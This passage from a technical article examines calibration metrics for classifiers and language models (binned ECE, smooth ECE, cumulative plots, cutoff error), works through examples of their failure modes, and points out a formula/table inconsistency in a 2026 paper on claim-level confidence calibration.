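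The argument from noise is weakest when someone has tuned a model to the metric. It depends on small changes in confidence being unrelated to which answers are right and where the bin edges fall. A developer who tries many recalibration methods and keeps the one with the lowest 15-bin ECE is selecting changes that are related to both. Some of the chosen method's lower score may come from opposite errors that cancel within a bin. With the coin-flip model, a developer can get a score of zero by using five bins instead of ten, without changing the model.

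The image results are a good reason not to dismiss published ECE scores for ordinary, overconfident image classifiers. They are much weaker evidence about scores from small test sets, recalibrated models, or language models that repeat the same few confidence values.

### Cumulative plots

Smoothing replaces the choice of bins with a choice of bandwidth. In *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions*, Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022) argue that every bandwidth sacrifices either detail or precision. A narrow kernel averages too few answers to be precise, and a wide one hides local errors. Smooth ECE sets the bandwidth by a rule, so users don't have to choose it, but the same trade-off remains.

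Their alternative, the cumulative plot, has no width to choose. With the answers sorted from lowest to highest confidence, the horizontal axis shows the fraction of answers included so far, and the vertical axis shows the sum of their residuals, y − f, divided by the total number of answers. The curve rises where the model is underconfident, falls where it is overconfident and stays roughly level where it is calibrated. The slope between any two points is the average residual of the answers between them. For the coin-flip model, the curve climbs to 0.04 over the answers at 0.62 and returns to zero over those at 0.78.

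The range of the curve, its highest value minus its lowest, summarises the plot in one number. For a calibrated model the curve is a random walk, and its range shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of answers n grows. With 1,000 answers at distinct confidences near 0.7, the expected range is about 0.023. The expected binned ECE for a similar model was 0.037 with 10 equally filled bins and 0.116 with 100.

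But the range can be much smaller than exact ECE. Suppose a model uses ten confidence levels equally often and alternates between being underconfident by 0.08 at one level and overconfident by 0.08 at the next. Its exact ECE is 0.08, and so is its binned ECE if each level has its own bin. Its cumulative curve rises by 0.008 and falls back five times, so the range is only 0.008. Slopes are also harder to judge by eye than distances from a diagonal.

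Smoothed diagrams also omit sharpness, as critics point out, meaning how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Binned diagrams and cumulative plots do not show it directly either. Chidambaram and Ge address the problem for smoothed diagrams by adding a band.

### When a model states only a few values

Language models often give a round number, such as 90 or 95, when asked for their confidence. Suppose a model assigns 0.90 confidence to half of its answers and gets 95% of them right, and assigns 0.95 to the other half and gets 90% of them right. Its exact ECE is 0.05, but its smooth ECE is 0.030 because the bell curves used for smoothing overlap and some of the opposite errors cancel.

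With ten equal-width bins, the ECE is either 0.05 or zero, depending on which bin includes a confidence of exactly 0.90, a detail that papers seldom mention. If the lower bin includes it, the two groups are in separate bins and the ECE is 0.05. If the upper bin includes it, both groups share a bin whose mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.925, so the ECE is zero.

Using one bin for each stated value avoids both problems and gives 0.05. This works well for values the model uses often, such as the three that made up 83% of GPT-5.2's answers in Dai and Wang's test. A value that appears only a few times still needs pooling with its neighbours, since its observed accuracy is mostly noise.

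### Acting on a forecast with a small smoothed error

In *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making*, Hartline, Wu and Yang (2025) describe a forecaster who gives a 50.01% chance of rain on half of the days, all of which are dry, and 49.99% on the other half, all of which are rainy. A walker takes an umbrella only when the forecast is above 50%. She gains 1 point when her choice suits the weather and nothing otherwise, so she earns 0 points every day. If she always carried the umbrella, she would average 0.5 points a day.

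As in the reversed two-question example, exact ECE detects the problem, with a value of 0.5001, while the distance from calibration is only 0.0001. Smooth ECE is about 0.006. A measure that barely changes when the forecast changes slightly can't detect a decision that flips at a threshold.

Exact ECE does limit how much the walker can lose by taking the forecasts at face value. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, reinterpreting the forecasts can raise anyone's average payoff by at most twice the exact ECE. For the walker, that limit is 1.0002, and doing the opposite of what the forecast suggests could gain a full point a day.

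Hartline, Wu and Yang propose repairing such forecasts, without seeing the outcomes, by adding random noise. If the distance from calibration is ε, noise of a typical size around √ε reduces both exact ECE and the loss from bad decisions to order √ε.

The proof starts from the nearest calibrated set of forecasts. Adding noise of typical size s to these forecasts raises their exact ECE by at most s on average. Adding the same noise to the original forecasts gives a result that differs by order ε/s, because the two sets differ by only ε on average and the noise largely hides that difference. The sum of s and ε/s is smallest when s is √ε, which gives a bound of order √ε. Hartline, Wu and Yang also prove that no other repair of this kind can guarantee an error of a smaller order.

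Smooth ECE provides a similar guarantee. If a user adds Gaussian noise to each confidence, with a standard deviation equal to the smooth ECE, and reflects any result outside the range 0 to 1 back into it, the exact ECE of the noisy confidences is at most 1.8 times the smooth ECE. The smoothed residuals contribute the smooth ECE, and the average size of the noise adds at most 0.8 times as much. With this noise, the walker's umbrella decisions become almost random, and she earns about 0.49 points a day instead of 0. The guarantee therefore applies only to someone who adds the noise before using the forecast, not to someone who acts on the exact confidence.

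Blurring is unnecessary if the calibration error changes gradually with confidence, because exact ECE is then already of order √ε. Many real models may satisfy this condition, but a finite sample cannot confirm it.

A forecaster who learns each day's outcome does better to aim for good decisions from the start. The best known methods for reducing the distance from calibration bring it down to order 1/√T after T days, and adding noise then gives an exact ECE of order 1/T^(1/4). Methods that directly minimize the worst decision loss bring it close to order 1/√T. Ignoring constants, after a million days the ECE is about 0.03 and the worst decision loss is about 0.001.

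### A compromise between testing and acting

*Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) defines a metric as testable if a finite sample can estimate it reliably, and actionable if a small value guarantees good decisions. Exact ECE is actionable but not testable, while the distance from calibration and smooth ECE are testable but not actionable.

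Their proposed compromise, cutoff calibration error, is the largest total residual in any interval of confidence:

cutoff error = max over intervals I of | E[ (y − f) × 1(f in I) ] |

Here 1(f in I) equals 1 if the confidence lies in the interval and 0 otherwise. In a sample, this measure is the range of the cumulative plot. It is at most the exact ECE and at least one ninth of the squared distance from calibration. For the umbrella forecasts it is 0.25, so it detects the problem.

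The decision guarantee concerns a user who acts when the forecast reaches a threshold τ, and for whom a false alarm costs τ and a miss costs 1 − τ. Rossellini and colleagues prove two bounds:

- Her average cost exceeds that of the best possible rule based on the forecast by at most the exact ECE.
- Her average cost exceeds that of the best monotone rule by at most twice the cutoff error.

A monotone rule that acts at 40% also acts at 60%. With a threshold of one half, following the umbrella forecasts gives a loss of 0.5 a day. The best monotone rule, always carrying the umbrella or never carrying it, gives a loss of 0.25, so the excess is 0.25, which is within the bound of 0.50. Rossellini and colleagues defend the restriction to monotone rules by arguing that nobody would take an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%.

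They also ran 100 simulations in which they fitted a standard logistic curve to 500 points from a known curve with a different shape, then made decisions at a threshold of 0.35. Models with a low exact ECE or a low cutoff error had little avoidable loss, but the distance from calibration was a poor guide to that loss. They calculated every measure from the known curve, so the simulations tested how the measures relate to avoidable loss, but not how well a sample estimates them.

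They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the value computed from a sample of n answers is within (20 + √(2 ln(1/δ)))/√n of the true value, for every distribution of the data. At δ = 0.05, that margin is 0.22 for 10,000 answers and 0.022 for a million. The 1/√n rate is as good as one could hope for, but the constant is too large for the bound to be useful on most test sets. The random-walk calculation above suggests that the typical error is far smaller than this bound.

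Under the same bounds, some recalibration methods have stronger guarantees than others. Isotonic regression reduces the cutoff error at a rate of 1/√n for every distribution. Platt scaling has no such guarantee. Rossellini and colleagues give an example in which it leaves a model miscalibrated even with unlimited data, because no S-shaped curve fits the true accuracies.

Cutoff error does not detect uninformative confidence either. Rossellini and colleagues describe a procedure that tests a model on held-out data and, if the model fails, returns the observed average as a constant forecast, which satisfies the procedure's guarantee.

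### Removing the reward for dishonest forecasts

The averaged two-bin calibration error, described in the previous section, addresses a different objection, which is that forecasters can score better on existing calibration measures by hiding what they know. For binned scores, Hartline and colleagues trace this to dividing each bin's squared total residual by the number of answers in the bin, as the squared version of binned ECE does. For an honest forecaster, the expected squared total is the sum of p(1 − p) over those answers, where p is the true probability. After the division, large and small bins contribute similar amounts of noise, so the score rises with the number of occupied bins, and a forecaster can lower it by giving every case the same probability.

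The proposed remedy is to leave out the division by bin size. The expected squares then have the same total however the forecaster groups her answers, and reporting a false probability can only add to it. The averaged two-bin error is one such measure. Another uses equal-mass bins, where dividing by bin size is harmless because all the bins are the same size.

A truthful measure can still give a low error to forecasts that mislead someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. If the forecasts are 49.99% and 50.01%, a randomly placed cut separates them only once in 5,000 tries, so their averaged two-bin error is about 0.000025. An honest forecaster who gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads would have an average error ten times as high, 0.00025, over 1,000 tosses.

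### What papers report in 2026

Several recent papers warn about binned ECE. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) notes that it is biased, depends on the number of bins and is easy to game with observed frequencies. *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (2026), which covers models that read optical pulse signals, recommends smooth ECE as one way to address the drawbacks of binning. However, it describes smooth ECE as the departure of a smoothed curve from the diagonal. That is the average distance in the smoothed diagram, which can differ considerably from smooth ECE.

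In much of this work, binned scores are still the main results and smooth scores serve as a check. In *Calibration without Ground Truth*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) correct an overconfident language model without labelled answers by using a weaker but better-calibrated model as a reference. Their main results use ten equal-width bins, and an appendix adds equal-mass bins and smooth ECE. They also report the Brier score, which would reveal whether the correction had improved calibration while making the predictions less informative.

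Other papers fix the bandwidth by hand. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), which studies whether language models are calibrated about the meaning of their answers, sets it to 0.05 so that the score behaves more like binned ECE with twenty bins, each 0.05 wide. The match is rough, because with this bandwidth opposite errors at nearby confidences cancel about as much as they would, on average, in randomly shifted bins 0.125 wide, or about eight bins.

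The choice of a fixed bandwidth can also affect which of two models looks better. The two-question model with confidences of 0.49 and 0.51 scores worse than the coin-flip model at a bandwidth of 0.05, but better at 0.10.

### A formula and a table that disagree

*Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports both binned and smooth scores for six language models. Its method splits each response into short factual claims and assigns a confidence to each. The paper compares this method with several others, including Platt scaling, cross-examination of one model by another (LMvsLM) and a claim checker called HalluMeasure. The test questions include trivia from TriviaQA and questions built around common misconceptions from TruthfulQA.

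| Model and method | Questions | ECE, 10 bins | Smooth ECE as printed | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, Platt scaling | TriviaQA | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.249 | 0.495 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Platt scaling | TriviaQA | 0.142 | 0.141 | 0.208 | 0.417 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, LMvsLM | TriviaQA | 0.242 | 0.122 | 0.242 | 0.500 |
| GPT-4o, claim-level method | TriviaQA | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.208 | 0.623 |
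| GPT-4o, HalluMeasure | TruthfulQA | 0.997 | 0.395 | 0.997 | 0.500 |

The paper's formula for smooth ECE, in the notation used here, is

∫ (1/n) Σ | K(t, fᵢ) × (fᵢ − yᵢ) | dt

It takes the absolute value of each weighted residual before summing, not after, so right and wrong answers at the same confidence can no longer cancel out. The result is the average of |f − y|, apart from weight lost beyond 0 and 1. A perfectly calibrated model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 would score 0.42 instead of zero.

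The numbers in the table can't come from the printed formula. The average of |f − y| is never below the average of (f − y)², which is the Brier score. For GPT-4o with the claim-level method, the formula would therefore give at least 0.208, or about half of that if the ends of the bell curves were cut off, but the table lists 0.007. The code evidently let positive and negative residuals cancel, and the misplaced absolute value is probably a misprint.

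Another problem in the table affects a comparison between methods. For Qwen2.5 on TriviaQA, Platt scaling beats LMvsLM on binned ECE, but LMvsLM appears better on smooth ECE. LMvsLM's ECE and Brier score are both 0.242 and its AUROC is 0.5, as they would be if every answer had a confidence of 1 and 24.2% were wrong. When confidence is constant, smooth ECE equals the gap between that confidence and the accuracy, so it should also be 0.242, but the table gives 0.122, almost exactly half.

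A likely cause is that the code cut off each bell curve at 1 instead of reflecting it back, which discards half of the residual for a confidence of 1. The kernel printed in the paper has no reflection. Cutting the curves off at both ends would also explain most of the drop in HalluMeasure's score on TruthfulQA, from 0.997 to 0.395. With the correct value for LMvsLM, the two scores rank the methods for Qwen2.5 in the same order.

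Abbasli and colleagues base their main conclusions on binned ECE, so this error does not overturn them. The two columns nearly agree where confidences are not close to 0 or 1 and the error is small. But this agreement doesn't show that the confidences are useful. Platt scaling on Llama-3.1 scores 0.013 on both measures, yet its Brier score and AUROC are about what a constant confidence of 0.5 would get.

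Giving every answer a confidence of 1 tests an implementation of smooth ECE for this fault, because the score should then equal the fraction of wrong answers.
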